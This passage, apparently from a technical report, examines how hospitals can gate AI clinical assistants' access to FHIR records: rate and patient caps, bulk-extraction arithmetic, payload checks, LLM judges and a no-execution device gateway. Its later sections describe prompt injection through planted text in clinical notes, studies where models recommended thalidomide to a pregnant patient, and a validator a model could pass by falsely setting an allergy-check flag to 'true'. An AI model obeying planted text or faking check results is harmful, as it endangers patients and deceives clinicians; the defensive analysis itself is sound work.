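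The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens. Each request uses one token, and the gateway adds *r* tokens per second until the bucket is full again. If the bucket is empty when a request arrives, the request waits or receives a 429 response.

Over a period of *t* seconds, the client can use at most the *b* tokens that were there at the start and the *rt* tokens that the gateway adds. The maximum number of requests is therefore:

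```
b + rt
```

Suppose a hospital sets *b* to 60 and *r* to 1 per second. An agent can send 60 requests at once and then one every second, which is fast enough for a clinician waiting for an answer. Over an eight-hour shift, which has 28,800 seconds, it can send 60 + 28,800 = 28,860 requests. If the hospital has 200,000 patients and each request is for a different one, a single account could request data on every patient within seven shifts.

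The client can go faster if it puts several patients into one search:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=123,456,789&code=4548-4
```

FHIR treats commas between values in a search parameter as "or", so one search can cover many patients. With 50 patients per search, 4,000 requests cover every patient in the hospital, and the limiter allows that many in about 66 minutes. The limiter prevents server overload, as designed, but does little to protect patients' records.

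### Requests, resources, patients and cost

A gateway can count other things besides requests. The numbers below are invented but realistic, and they show how differently the same activity can look depending on the count:

| Activity | Requests | Resources returned | Distinct patients | Work for the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews one chart | 27 | 600 | 1 | Low |
| `$everything` for a patient with a long history | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | Moderate |
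| One HbA1c search for each of 5,000 patients | 5,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | Low per request |
| A list of 5,000 patients in pages of 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Moderate |
| A count of all patients with an HbA1c above 9% | 1 | 0 | None returned | High |

Limits on the number of requests are the easiest to enforce, because the gateway can count requests without interpreting FHIR. But a limit of 200 requests would still allow a model to retrieve a list of 5,000 patients, because one request can return many records.

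A limit on resources returned would catch that list, but it would also catch one patient's long history, which contains the same number of resources. The gateway also cannot count the resources until the response arrives. It can then withhold a response that exceeds the limit, but the server will already have processed the request.

The number of distinct patients distinguishes the first two activities from the next two. A gateway that confines each query to one patient already identifies that patient from the request, so it can count patients before it forwards anything. A gateway that allows searches across patients has to count them from the patient references in the responses.

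A cost limit assigns each query points based on the work it is likely to cause the server. A search within one patient's record might use 1 point, and a search with a condition on another resource might use 50. This stops a client from overloading the server with a few difficult queries, which a request limit would not prevent. However, the points only estimate computing time. The 5,000 small HbA1c searches need little computing time but harm privacy far more than one slow count, although a few well-chosen counts can also reveal a person's diagnosis.

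A hospital can protect the server with a token bucket, which limits the rate of requests, and limit extraction by capping the number of distinct patients whose records a client can retrieve. Limits on resources and query computation are mainly useful for clients that are allowed to search across patients.

### How many calls a clinical agent needs

Any of these limits must be high enough to allow normal work. PhysicianBench is a useful guide because it recorded how many tool calls models made on realistic tasks. Across the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the average per task ranged from 16.2 calls for Claude Opus 4.7 to 42.4 for Kimi-K2.6. The software stopped a run after 100 turns.

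The most successful model, GPT-5.5, averaged 41.9 calls and completed 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, completing 32% with an average of 25.2 calls. Where GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.6, it made markedly more calls, and Liu and colleagues suggest that exploring the record more deeply grounded its answers more firmly in it. A tight request limit could therefore make an agent less accurate. More calls do not guarantee success, though, since Kimi-K2.6 made the most calls and completed only 17% of the tasks.

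These figures slightly overstate the traffic at a gateway, because the file-writing tool does not contact the FHIR server. They also come from older models, whose successors may search more or less. A hospital should measure its own assistant's traffic before setting a limit.

Suppose a clinician uses an assistant for 40 patients in a day, at 42.4 calls each. That makes 1,696 calls, or about 6% of the 28,860 that the token bucket allowed. The hospital could limit a shift to 1,700 calls by slowing the refill to one token about every 17.6 seconds. The first task of 42 calls would run at full speed but leave only 18 tokens. If the clinician started a similar task straight away, its last 24 calls would take about seven minutes.

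A better design keeps the fast refill and adds a separate daily limit of 1,700 requests. Those requests could still reach 1,700 patients, so the daily limit cannot replace a limit on patients.

PhysicianBench is less useful for setting a limit on how many patients' records an agent can open. Each task ran on a server that held one patient's record, so the agent had no second patient to look up. Real work sometimes requires more than one record, for example when a doctor treating a newborn has to check the mother's record for infections.

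### A cap of 40 patients a day

To enforce a cap of 40 distinct patients a day, the gateway keeps a daily list of patient identifiers for each user. It allows any request for a patient already on the list. If the patient is new, the gateway adds the identifier and allows the request only if the list has fewer than 40 entries. An agent can therefore make hundreds of requests about the same patient, and they count as one patient toward the cap.

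Several details determine whether the cap holds:

- The gateway should attach the list to the user and not to the access token, because a token may last only five minutes and each new one would bring a new budget. It should not attach it to the client program either, because hundreds of clinicians may share one MCP server.
- All copies of the gateway need the same list. If four copies each kept their own, a client could reach 160 patients.
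- A list that empties at midnight allows 40 patients just before and 40 just after. A window that always covers the last 24 hours prevents this.
- A patient should count even if the search finds nothing, since an empty result can also be informative.

With this cap, one account can reach 40 patients in a shift instead of 28,860, a reduction by a factor of about 720. Someone who controls more accounts can multiply the budget, provided that each account takes different patients:

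| Accounts | Patients per day | Days to take 10,000 patients | Days to take 200,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 25 | 500 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 3 | 50 |

An attacker can reach a hundred accounts by compromising one assistant that serves a hundred clinicians. If the attacker controls the MCP server, or plants text that many users' assistants will read, they can use each clinician's budget. A second cap on the client program helps, but the hospital would have to set it near the real daily total for all users, so an attacker could still use whatever the clinicians left over.

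Slow collection is harder to stop. Under a daily cap of 40 patients, a clinician who sees 25 leaves room for 15 more, and a misled assistant could retrieve the records of 15 strangers every day. A monthly cap on the number of different patients reduces this, because the clinician's returning patients are counted only once. Suppose the clinician's appointments over 20 working days involve 350 different people. Fifteen strangers a day would raise the total to 650, well above a monthly cap of 400. Two strangers a day would raise it only to 390, so the assistant could still collect the records of 480 strangers in a year.

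The right cap also depends on the job. A receptionist may open 200 charts a day, while a psychiatrist may open eight. A single cap high enough for the receptionist would let the psychiatrist's account open 192 more charts a day than the psychiatrist uses. If an assistant uses a service account, the gateway cannot count each user's requests separately, and a cap high enough for the whole hospital would not restrict any one user. A cap also doesn't limit which patients' charts an account can open, so a celebrity's chart counts the same as any other.

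### Records requested under false pretences

The cap depends on the hospital knowing who its users are. In a US lawsuit about health information networks, through which many organisations share records, the plaintiffs allege that some requesters lied about who they were and why they needed the records. The case does not concern language models, but a gateway that accepts requests from outside organisations would face the same problem.

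TEFCA and Carequality are national frameworks that set rules for exchanging clinical data, so a provider can obtain a patient's records from other providers' systems. The company Health Gorilla connects clients to these frameworks. Epic and several healthcare providers sued Health Gorilla and some of its clients in a federal court in California on 13 January 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*.

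The plaintiffs allege that the defendants improperly obtained nearly 300,000 patient records. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* explains that they accuse the companies of requesting records for treatment and then using them for other purposes, such as marketing them to lawyers seeking clients for class actions. The complaint describes shell companies, fictitious websites and fake provider numbers, and alleges that the companies created new entities when caught. Health Gorilla rejects the allegations and says that it suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of them, and that Epic is using litigation to deter competition.

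One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in a judgment agreed with the plaintiffs in March that its planned care for patients "did not happen" and that it had instead requested and summarised medical records and given them to law firms. Epic announced on 2 April that the court had entered the judgment, which permanently bars GuardDog from both frameworks. GuardDog's co-owner has since qualified the admissions, saying in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that the patients had signed authorizations and that the services were for treatment. In the newsletter post *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, healthapiguy notes that the admissions do not technically bind the other defendants, although the plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

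Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported on 4 June that Epic was dropping those claims. In its timeline of the case, *Abuse on the interoperability networks unauthorized access to patient data*, Epic still maintains that someone took the records through SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. The timeline also reports a sworn declaration in which SelfRx's founder says the company requested records for 21 patients and denies knowing who took the rest.

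That declaration is the latest event in Epic's timeline. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reports that the GuardDog judgment left the claims against the other defendants in place. Health Gorilla has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs should have used the frameworks' own dispute procedures. The court scheduled a hearing on that motion for 23 April, but the timeline lists no ruling.

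If the allegations are true, volume limits might have reduced the damage. According to the complaint, a company called RavillaMed obtained more than 17,000 patient records from Epic's customers in August 2025, or about 550 a day. A cap of 40 patients a day would have limited it to 1,240 that month. But RavillaMed presented itself as a provider of chronic care management, and a genuine provider with 17,000 patients might have requested as many records. To set a fair cap, the network would need to know how many patients the company treats.

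The plaintiffs also say that RavillaMed sent back far fewer records than it took, which they call unusual for a provider because treatment normally generates new records. A gateway could calculate the ratio of records sent to records taken for each organisation. This would be a weak test on its own, because the complaint also alleges that defendants added clinically useless documents to the networks to appear to be treating patients.

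A cap depends on reliable registration of each identity. The alleged new companies would defeat it in the same way as extra accounts, because each would start with an empty list. If SelfRx's founder is right, a cap on SelfRx would have limited the extraction but also shut out SelfRx itself, because its 21 patients would have had to compete for places with requests from an unknown party. The gateway would also have recorded those requests under the wrong company.

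### When a limit obstructs lawful access

Some people and organisations have a right to large amounts of data, and a limit that stops an attacker can stop them too. A research programme approved to study 50,000 patients would need 1,250 days under a cap of 40 patients a day. A patient who wants her whole record in an app of her choice may need hundreds of requests within a few minutes.

US law treats some obstacles of this kind as information blocking. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits practices that are likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless they are required by law or covered by a regulatory exception. The prohibition applies to healthcare providers, developers of certified health software, and health information networks and exchanges. Providers violate it only if they know that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere.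 Developers, networks and exchanges also violate it if they should have known that a practice was likely to interfere. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* notes that developers can lose their certification for information blocking.

Slowing a client down can count as interference, so a hospital that throttles requests should know which exception it relies on. Two are relevant:

| Exception | What it can justify | Main conditions |
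|---|---|---|
| Security | A cap on distinct patients, to limit what a stolen or misled account can take | The cap must address a specific security risk, and the hospital must apply it consistently and without discrimination |
| Health IT performance | Throttling an app that is slowing down the record system | The throttling must last no longer than necessary and must also be consistent and non-discriminatory |

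A hospital normally meets the security exception with a written policy based on an assessment of its own risks. Without one, it has to justify the practice on the facts of the case and show that no reasonable alternative would interfere less. A hospital that measured its assistants' traffic and recorded why it chose a limit of 40 patients would have a much stronger justification than one that kept a vendor's default setting.

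The performance exception can justify using a token bucket to slow an app that sends 500 requests a second, but not a permanent cap of 40 patients, because the server can easily handle more.

These exceptions may change. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026) links a January 2025 deregulation order to several proposed rules, some of them meant to speed up AI adoption and loosen regulation of health information exchange. Hospitals should check the current text of the exceptions before relying on them.

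The condition about discrimination matters because the company that supplies the record system may also sell an assistant. If outside assistants were capped at 40 patients and the vendor's own assistant had no cap for the same work, the hospital would struggle to defend the cap as a security measure. Particle Health, a competitor of Epic that supplies medical records to other businesses, has made a related complaint and sued Epic for monopolisation. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but allowed the main antitrust claims to continue, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. Epic says that it was protecting patients' privacy, and points out that the judge found a corrective plan Carequality had imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable".

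The objection is strongest against a single low limit for every client. A hospital can meet most of it by setting limits according to what each client is for:

| Client | Distinct patients | Requests | Bulk export |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's own app | 1, or a few for a parent or carer | Enough to fetch a full record quickly | Refuse |
| A clinician's assistant | A daily and a monthly cap that suit the role | Enough for about 40 calls per patient | Refuse |
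| An approved research programme | The members of its group | Enough to start the export and collect the files | Allow for that group only |

The patient's app needs hardly any protection against bulk extraction because its token covers only her record. The research programme can retrieve in an afternoon records that would take more than three years to retrieve through the clinician's assistant. If that assistant is limited to forty patients, the hospital still has to decide what happens when a forty-first arrives in the emergency department.

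## Inspecting the content of a request

A client can stay within every cap on how many records it takes and still do harm with one write, for example by ordering the wrong dose for the right patient. Payload inspection means examining the content a request carries, such as the body of a write or its free text. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues gave their models write tools that create medication orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments, and messages to patients. A gateway could inspect all of these before forwarding them.

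Suppose patient 123 has low potassium and Dr Osei's assistant orders a replacement dose:

```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest

{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/123" },
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [ { "code": "[potassium chloride]" } ] },
  "dosageInstruction": [ {
    "text": "Take once today with food",
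    "doseAndRate": [ {
      "doseQuantity": { "value": 40, "unit": "mEq" } } ] } ]
}
```

The unit is the milliequivalent, which American hospitals use for potassium. The token covers patient 123 and allows the assistant to create orders, so the checks described so far would let this request through.

### What each check can decide

A gateway can apply six kinds of check to a body like this. The table lists them from the most certain to the least.

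| Check | Basis for the decision | A write it stops | A harmful write it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and syntax | A size limit and the rules of JSON | A body that breaks off halfway | An order with no dose |
| Schema and FHIR profile | Published rules for each field | An order with no dose | An order for 40 g instead of 40 mEq |
| Code systems and units | Lists of valid codes and units | An order for 40 g | An order for 400 mEq |
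| Numeric ranges | Limits that the hospital chose | An order for 400 mEq | 40 mEq for a patient whose potassium is already high |
| Current state of the record | Other data about the patient | 40 mEq for a patient whose potassium is already high | Penicillin for a patient whose allergy nobody recorded |
| Meaning of free text | A judgement about language | A message telling the patient to take ten tablets when the order specifies two | A fluent letter that gives the wrong diagnosis |

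According to HL7, validation checks whether a resource contains only defined content, whether each field occurs an allowed number of times, whether values and codes fit their types, whether fields that depend on each other agree, and whether the resource meets its profiles. A profile is a set of extra rules for a resource type. FHIR's own rules require a medication order to include a medication and a patient but not a dose, though a hospital can require a dose in a profile.

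Validation mostly catches notation errors. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) had three small open models each produce structured decisions for 320 invented cases, for a total of 960 outputs. A validator passed 89% of them at first, and 99% after it returned its list of errors to the model for up to three repair attempts. Of the 106 outputs that failed at first, 102 had formatting errors, such as "BD" for "twice daily" where American systems expect "BID".

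The validator also rejected doses that some models wrote in mg/kg/hour, a normal unit for infusions based on body weight, because its list of permitted units contained only five simple ones. It did not check codes against a catalogue, so it would have accepted a nonexistent code in the right format. Shen did not assess whether the decisions were clinically correct.

One of Shen's rules shows how a schema can create false assurance. It required each output to include two flags set to `true`, one for allergy checking and one for drug interactions. If a model wrote `false`, the validator returned an error requiring a correction. The model could then pass by changing `false` to `true`, even if nothing had checked the patient's allergies. A gateway should not accept such a field as proof, but it can search the patient's AllergyIntolerance resources itself.

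Validation leaves most content errors in place. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that turns clinical notes into FHIR resources and repairs whatever a validator rejects. The researchers checked the results for 20 notes by hand and found 42 remaining errors, only 3 of which violated the schema. The other 39 were 17 missed items, 12 wrong codes, 8 wrong links and 2 invented items.

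A gateway needs rules for each drug to check units and ranges. A dose of 40 g of potassium chloride contains about 13 times as much potassium as 40 mEq, and the gateway can refuse it if the hospital has listed mEq as the only unit for that drug. An upper limit, for example 60 mEq, would stop an order for 400 mEq. A useful range also depends on how the drug is given and on the patient's age, because 60 mEq would be far too high a limit for a baby.

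A FHIR server can check whether an update is based on the current version of a record without needing any clinical rules. Suppose the assistant reads a prescription at 10:00, a pharmacist stops the drug at 10:05, and the assistant saves its older copy with a small change at 10:06. The save would restart the drug. To prevent this, the server gives each version of a resource a tag, and the client sends back the tag of the version it read in the `If-Match` header. In Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags*, an update with an outdated tag fails with error 412. The header is optional on many servers, but the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* requires it for every update, and a gateway can impose the same rule.

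A new order has no earlier version, so this method cannot check the potassium order. The gateway would instead have to look up the latest potassium result and compare it with a threshold. Someone would have to write and maintain that clinical rule, and it could still give the wrong answer if the record is wrong or incomplete.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A hospital could use a second language model to judge what fixed rules cannot. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared the two approaches. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks on a simulated health record and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error. Six open models, acting as judges, and a rule-based checker with access to the full record then looked for the errors. The judges received the task, the tool calls, the server's responses and the agent's reasoning.

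| Error | Copies | Found by the rules | Found by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts a test result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
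| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Test result misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges found 97%. But Ghafouri used only correct runs that had already passed the rules, so the study does not show how often the rules would refuse a correct order.

A gateway would do worse than these judges because it never receives the task description, which helped them find the wrong codes. The judges also relied on the server's responses. When they received only the task, the tool calls and the final answer, they flagged about 40% of the correct runs, compared with 7% when they also received the responses. A judge at the gateway would therefore need to keep earlier responses, and the host would have to send it the clinician's instruction.

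When errors are rare, even a good judge's warnings are mostly false. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. In 1,000 runs, it would give about 34 warnings, and 25 or 26 of them would be false. At an error rate of 5%, 63% of its warnings would be correct. The actual error rate depends on the model. Two open models broke at least one rule in a quarter of Ghafouri's 1,260 unmodified runs, though in many of those cases they also failed the task.

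Despite being trained on medical data, the judge model MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Checking each dose against a fixed range would also have caught them, with very little computation. A gateway should therefore run its fixed checks first and use a judge only for requests those checks can't decide.

### The University of Lübeck's device gateway

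*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, University of Lübeck, September 2026) presents a gateway design that applies several of these checks to medical devices. The gateway connects the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to Service-Oriented Device Connectivity (SDC), a family of standards that monitors, ventilators and other bedside devices use to share their state. Models can read measurements and alarms through the gateway. To propose a change, they call a dry-run tool, which checks the proposal and returns a verdict but cannot carry it out.

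In one example, a tool receives a proposal to set a ventilator's inspired oxygen, the share of oxygen in the air it delivers, to 45%. The gateway runs five checks:

| Check | Why 45% passes | A proposal it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The value is a number in the expected field | "High" instead of a number |
| Range | 45 lies between 21 and 100 | 15% |
| Target | The device and the operation are on the allowlist | A change to an unlisted device |
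| Freshness | The device's readings are recent | A proposal based on readings older than the limit, 5 seconds in one test |
| Policy | The policy permits this dry run | An operation that the policy excludes |

Ordinary air contains 21% oxygen and pure oxygen is 100%, so the range allows every setting that makes physical sense. A setting of 45% might be a sensible increase for a patient breathing ordinary air, but it would be a dangerous cut for a patient with failing lungs who needs 80%. The gateway gives the same result for both patients, and Gerlach and Fischer exclude clinical appropriateness from the gateway's guarantees.

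Their guarantee is narrower. The no-execution property states that no request from a model causes a device operation. For every request *q* and every device *d*:

```
W(q) = 0   and   state of d after q = state of d before q
```

W(*q*) is the number of device operations that request *q* triggers. The second condition makes sense only in a test where nothing else changes the device, because a real patient's heart rate changes by itself.

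Several safeguards keep the gateway from writing to devices. It refuses to start with a configuration that enables writes, and its connection to the devices offers only discovery and reading. Every dry-run result must also state that nothing was executed. If a person approves a proposal, the gateway checks it again and refuses it if the device's state has changed. If the proposal passes, the gateway records the approval but does not execute the proposal.

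Gerlach and Fischer read all 12 of the prototype's resources and called its tools seven times, and a counter recorded no attempted device operations. In seven policy tests, the gateway accepted three valid proposals as dry runs and refused four others. It also responded as intended to 14 sequences of events such as late, missing or invalid readings. Five language models answered questions about device states, and 414 of their 420 answers passed. In three of the six failures, a model wrote that no alarm was active but set the alarm field to `true`, which would have misled any program that read only the field.

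These tests ran entirely in software with a simulated monitor and ventilator, and the researchers had no physical device or clinical network to test. When they connected the gateway to another group's example device program, the gateway read the data but recognised none of the 11 measurement codes, which it correctly labelled as unknown. The researchers also assumed that nobody had compromised the computer running the gateway. The tests support the no-execution property for this prototype but do not prove it for every possible request.

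A hospital could build a similar boundary in front of a FHIR server. FHIR's `$validate` operation checks a resource without storing it, so the gateway could permit `$validate` and refuse requests to create the resource. It could also accept only medication requests with the status `draft` and the intent `proposal`, and leave a clinician to turn them into orders. Accepting drafts is safe only if no other system, such as an automated pharmacy, acts on them.

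### Planted text in a clinical note

The Lübeck gateway prevents a misled model from operating a device, but it does not prevent anyone from misleading the model. Clinical notes contain text from many sources, including letters from other hospitals, messages from patients and passages that staff copied from older notes. Anyone who can add text to one of these sources can attempt prompt injection. The attack passes through the gateway in this order:

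```
GET  [base]/DocumentReference?patient=123     an ordinary search for notes
→    the notes, including the planted text    the attack arrives in a response
POST [base]/MedicationRequest                 the model writes a valid order
```

A gateway that inspects only requests misses the planted text, because the text is in the response. The order that follows can have the right patient, a real drug code and a dose within range, and every field can match an order that Dr Osei might have wanted.

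The gateway could search responses for planted text, but it would first have to find and decode each note. FHIR stores the text of a note in Base64, either inside the DocumentReference or in a separate Binary resource. The gateway would also need other software to read a scanned letter.

### How often medical models follow planted text

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave the unsafe recommendation being tested in 102 of the 108 conversations that contained an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 that did not (3.7%). The researchers also tested larger models on one scenario, in which the injection promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5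 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. These models are now more than a year old. The injections were in the user's message, so the rates do not show how often a model would follow an injection in a clinical note.

How often an injection leads to a harmful answer depends heavily on where it appears. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases and tested 13 models on it. With the injection in the user's question and no defence, between 64% and 99% of answers could have caused serious harm. With the injection in a retrieved document, which is closer to a clinical note, the range was 2% to 64%. Models with medical training did not do reliably better. For injections in documents, the rate was 53% for Meditron-70B, a medical model, and 8% for Qwen-2.5-72B, a general one.

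The absolute rates in *MPIB* may be too high because the researchers used another language model to grade the answers for harm, and they counted the 27% of its verdicts that were unreadable as unsafe. A combination of filters tested in the paper reduced Meditron-70B's rate for documents from 53% to 38%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless questions from 16% to 34%.

Planted text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one misleading passage to each of 591 exam cases and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. They tested single models and teams of models that discussed each case. The teams changed their answers in 27% of cases with Qwen and 61% with Llama. Discussion did not consistently protect the teams, because every member read the same passage.

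Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, reduced these rates to 19% and 36%. Most existing defences look for instructions to the model, and they missed passages that read like a colleague's clinical judgement. When asked to compare the planted passage with the patient's symptoms and test results, the same models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had previously followed it.

Sakib and colleagues turned this into a defence. It separates findings, such as test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses, and removes any judgement that the findings do not support. The teams' rates fell to 4% and 7%, but the defence also removes some true judgements. On the hardest questions, a true note raised the Qwen team's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but with the defence on, accuracy was only 52%. The defence also does not check the findings themselves, so it would not detect a false potassium result.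 Real charts are longer than exam cases and spread over many notes, which may change these figures.

### Injection detectors and false alarms

A detector is usually a small model that scores a piece of text and flags it if the score is above a threshold. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the tool results that AI agents receive. Two of the test sets came from simulated agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench covers customer service. A third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows false alarms for four of the detectors at their normal thresholds. The last three columns show the share of injections each detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless text.

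| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks with a false alarm | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data contained more than a thousand BIPIA inputs, which probably explains the difference. In AgentDojo, it gave the maximum score to a message confirming a password change. Horizon-Labs, which had trained on text that resembled tool results, did best on both agent tests. None of these tests used FHIR responses, so a hospital would have to measure false alarms on its own responses.

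Clinical notes may be unusually hard for detectors because they are full of instructions, such as "stop metformin before the scan". *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a layered defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless texts, most of them because their wording resembled instructions. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained specifically on injections wrongly blocked 38% and 47% of difficult harmless inputs. Raising the threshold for blocking may not help, because about a third of the wrongly blocked inputs scored above 0.9, and a threshold high enough to let them through would also let many attacks through.

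A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to every tool result. If a task produced 27 results, the PhysicianBench average, and the detector's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

```
1 − 0.99^27 ≈ 24%
```

Nearly a quarter of tasks would trigger an alarm even with no attack in progress. Alarms are also less informative when attacks are rare. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains planted text, and the detector catches 82% of attacks, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo. In a million results, it would catch 82 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would point to an attack.

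These detection rates are also upper limits, because the tests used fixed attacks, and attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed more often.

### Combining detection with limited authority

Detectors are still useful as one layer of defence. A hospital can add one without changing the model or the record system, and the better ones catch most attacks that resemble their training data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, recommends several layers of defence for health systems. Liu likewise treats a detector as a filter to combine with system-level defences, which do not depend on recognising an injection.

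Limits on what the assistant may do, such as the strict HbA1c rule or the Lübeck gateway's no-execution property, still work when a detector misses an attack. A hospital that must prioritise should therefore tighten these limits before trying to recognise every attack.

This approach has two gaps. An assistant that places orders must have permission to do so, so planted text can still cause a harmful order within the permitted range. A model can also give bad advice without sending any request. If planted text causes it to tell Dr Osei that patient 123's potassium is low, she may enter the order herself, and the gateway will have no request from the assistant to refuse. Checks on what the model reads, such as a detector or the comparison with findings that Sakib and colleagues propose, offer some protection in both cases.

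The gateway's response to an alarm matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If the gateway withholds a flagged note, a false alarm could hide an allergy from the clinician. It could instead deliver the note, warn the clinician and refuse writes from the assistant for the rest of the task. At a false alarm rate of 1%, clinicians would have to enter orders by hand in about a quarter of tasks, but they could still read every note.

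## Whether the request is needed

An assistant can also read more of a record than it needs when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Dr Osei asks whether patient 123's diabetes is under control. The model needs the HbA1c results and probably the medication list, but it also sends this request:

```
GET [base]/Patient/123
```

Dr Osei's token covers patient 123 and allows the assistant to read Patient resources, so the gateway forwards the request. The response contains the patient's name, address and telephone number, which are irrelevant to the answer.

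Access is authorized if the user's permissions allow it, and necessary if the assistant could not do the task properly without it. A gateway can check authorization from the token and its scopes, but checking necessity requires a description of the task, which a FHIR request does not contain.

### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 protects health information linked to an identifiable person, known as protected health information (PHI). Under the minimum necessary standard in HIPAA's Privacy Rule, hospitals and insurers must take reasonable steps to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose.

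*Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists several exemptions. The minimum necessary standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests records for treatment, when a hospital discloses records to a provider for treatment, or when patients obtain their own information.

HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* explains that disclosures for treatment are exempt from the minimum necessary standard, but uses for treatment are not. A disclosure releases information outside the organisation, while a use keeps it inside. Dr Osei's assistant reads the hospital's own records to help her treat a patient, so the standard applies.

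Hospitals usually meet the minimum necessary standard by setting access for each role. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR) requires a hospital to identify which classes of staff need protected health information (PHI), which categories of PHI each class needs, and under what conditions. The hospital must then make reasonable efforts to keep access within those limits. Its policy may give doctors access to entire records if it says so explicitly and includes a justification.

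| Situation | Does the standard apply? | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Another hospital requests records to treat the patient | No | Nothing under this standard |
| A doctor reads the hospital's own records to treat the patient | Yes | Limit access by role |
| An insurer receives the same kind of billing data every month | Yes | Follow a standard protocol |
| An insurer makes an unusual request for old notes | Yes | Review the request individually |

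Only the last row involves a test of each request, and even then the hospital may rely on the insurer's judgement of what the insurer needs, if that is reasonable in the circumstances. HHS says that uses inside the hospital do not need case-by-case review. HHS's *In limiting access, are covered entities required to completely restructure existing workflow* adds that hospitals do not have to rebuild their workflow systems to comply.

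A hospital is therefore choosing a stricter rule than the law imposes if it makes its gateway check whether each of an assistant's reads is necessary. It has good reasons to consider doing so. A doctor with access to a whole record opens only the parts that seem worth the time, while an assistant can read all of it in seconds. Each read also makes copies, and *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) points out that adding patient data to a model's prompt can copy PHI into prompt logs, search indexes and the systems of an outside model provider.

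Official guidance offers little help with agents. HHS issued its guidance in 2002 and revised it in 2003. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS on health data, urged the department to update the guidance and address known barriers to applying the standard. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reported in March that no regulator had published guidance on the specific security requirements for autonomous AI agents in healthcare.

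A revised Privacy Rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals must comply 180 days later, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). Under the proposed version, which NCVHS (2026) summarised in April, the minimum necessary standard would not apply to disclosures to health plans for coordinating an individual patient's care. A hospital whose assistant answers insurers should check the final wording.

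### Identifiers that never appear in the answer

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often models retrieve identifiers they do not need. Five models had access to three tools. One returned ten identifiers, including the patient's name, telephone number and social security number. Its description included an instruction to use it only when a task explicitly required such information. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers or dates.

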